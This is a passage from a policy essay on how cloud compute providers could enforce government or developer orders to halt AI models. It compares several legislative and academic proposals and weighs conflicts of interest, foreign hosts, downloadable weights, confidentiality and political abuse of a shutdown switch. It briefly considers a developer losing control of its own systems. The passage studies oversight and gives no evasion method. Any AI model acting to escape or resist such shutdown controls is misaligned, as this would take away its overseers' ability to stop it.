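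Some cloud hosts serve several competing developers and could hold them to the same limit. AWS, for example, could put the same limit in its contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI, so that neither would lose business to the other by accepting it. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts add AI safety rules to their terms of service even without a new law. But if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed among themselves on a limit, a developer could accuse them of conspiring against a competitor. Legislation could protect them from such a claim.

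| Proposal | Who gives the order | Who carries it out | What someone must verify | What it can halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues' four roles | Regulator, or the host under its own terms | Host | Customer's identity; type and size of its work | Everything the customer runs on that host |
| US draft rule of 2024 | Nobody; hosts report to officials | Host | Identity of foreign customers; large training runs | Nothing directly |
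| SB 1047 | Developer, under its written conditions | Developer; hosts could stop customers' training | Cost and size of training; customers' intentions | Training and all copies the developer controls |
| Barnett and colleagues' global halt | Governments together | Data centre operators, under inspection | Where the chips are and how operators use them | Potentially all training and use |
| AI Act | European Commission | Developer | A breach of the law or a serious risk | Sales in the EU |
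| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Company that operates and sells the model | That an incident occurred; later, that the model stopped | Customer access, or the whole model |

Legislators have mostly made developers and operators responsible for stopping a model. This is sensible when those companies cooperate, because they can identify the right model and leave everything else running. Compute providers are more useful as a backup if a developer refuses an order or loses control of its own systems. A law could require the developer to act first and let officials turn to its compute providers if it missed a deadline. The providers would need to know in advance which machines to stop, or they might shut down far more than the dangerous model.

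### Hosts that would be policing their own investments

Amazon and Google would lose money if they enforced a long halt against Anthropic, so they might be slow to report a violation or interpret the evidence in Anthropic's favor. In 2024, Heim and colleagues acknowledged the close ties between hosts and developers but expected their proposals to have only a limited effect on competition. The financial stakes have become much larger since then.

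A government could reduce this problem by giving hosts less discretion. If Cloud A had to report every run above a fixed size, its opinion of Tarn would hardly matter, and auditors could compare its reports with its electricity use and bills. This would also protect Tarn if Cloud A wanted to exaggerate a danger to help its own model. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 shows that a large stake does not always keep a host quiet, but officials had to decide within a day how seriously to take it.

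The government could instead control the switch and let companies sue for damages if it stopped a model needlessly. Officials would not share a host's financial reasons to hesitate, but they would need access to several cloud companies' control planes, and that access would be a very attractive target for hackers. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch could itself cause a disaster. An attacker who stole access to a switch covering every major cloud could indeed shut down services across the country. This danger seems smaller if each host keeps its own controls and acts on a verified order.

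Some developers are their own compute providers. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, and SpaceXAI runs Grok in Memphis. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to these companies, so that Google could not avoid them by describing its data centres as internal. This would close the legal loophole, but no independent company would be there to notice a violation or stop the machines. Barnett and colleagues suggest inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras, and consider continuous monitoring technically ready. An inspector at Google would have to do much of what a separate cloud company might do in Anthropic's case.

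### Foreign hosts and downloadable weights

Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on many governments adopting it, because developers can move to hosts in other countries. The United States could pressure foreign hosts by attaching conditions to the chips it lets them buy, but it has been inconsistent about this. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

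Other governments may also resist a system that gives the United States more control. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, wants to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. If Europe moved those systems to its own clouds, a US order to compute providers would reach less of the world. Chavez argues that the United States can't credibly promise never to cut off its allies, but could reassure them by setting clear rules for when it would do so.

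Models are harder to shut down through compute providers when their developers publish the weights. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the June order, argues that export controls work only on something that "lives in one place". It notes that the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released capable models for anyone to download at about the time the order took Fable 5 offline. It accepts that the releases did not prove these models were as good as Mythos at hacking.

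Compute providers could refuse to run a banned model even if its weights were public, but a customer could load it on rented machines without telling the provider, so the best time to act is before the weights are published. Barnett and colleagues see no technical barrier to restricting the release of dangerous weights, although a restriction in one country would not bind developers in another.

### Customers' secrets

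Verification could expose valuable information, particularly when the host is also a competitor. The number of chips Anthropic uses for a training run could help Google guess how large the next Claude model will be. Heim and colleagues answer that hosts already have most of the necessary information because they need it for billing. They propose that hosts keep the detailed records and give regulators only what a law or warrant requires. They also point out that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals, and that only a few large companies train frontier models.

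These arguments work reasonably well for counting chips and hours, but they are weaker if a regulator wants to know what data a developer used or whether it ran a safety test. A host can't currently check either without looking at the developer's code or data. "Confidential computing" might eventually let a developer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues thought it needed more research. Until it is ready, sending a government inspector to the developer would probably be safer than letting a competing host read the developer's files.

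Strict confidentiality also limits what hosts can find out about their customers' activities, as Microsoft's investigation of Unit 8200 showed. Routine reports on chip use would make hosts more likely to notice a large unlicensed training run, but would not have revealed what was in the unit's archive.

### Preventing abuse of the switch

An official who can order every host to stop a model could use that power against a company for political reasons. Rozenshtein criticised the June order as "standardless" and noted that it came while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Amodei also called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions in his proposal for a government veto.

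Leaving hosts out of the law would not remove this danger, because the government stopped Fable 5 without any special powers over hosts. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the four roles Heim and colleagues proposed can serve very different systems of control. A host that enforces a government's export rules could also monitor members of a shared computing project and impose graduated penalties under rules the members had agreed on. The safeguards therefore depend mainly on who can give the host orders and what evidence they need to do so.

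The AI Kill Switch Act contains some protections. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, choose a response proportionate to the incident and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

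These protections would probably be too slow for a company that had done nothing wrong. The first appeal goes to the department that issued the order, and the model would stay offline in the meantime. The same court took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. A stronger version of the bill could make an order expire after two weeks unless a judge renewed it following an independent technical assessment. Officials could still act within hours in an emergency, but they would soon have to show their evidence to someone outside their department.
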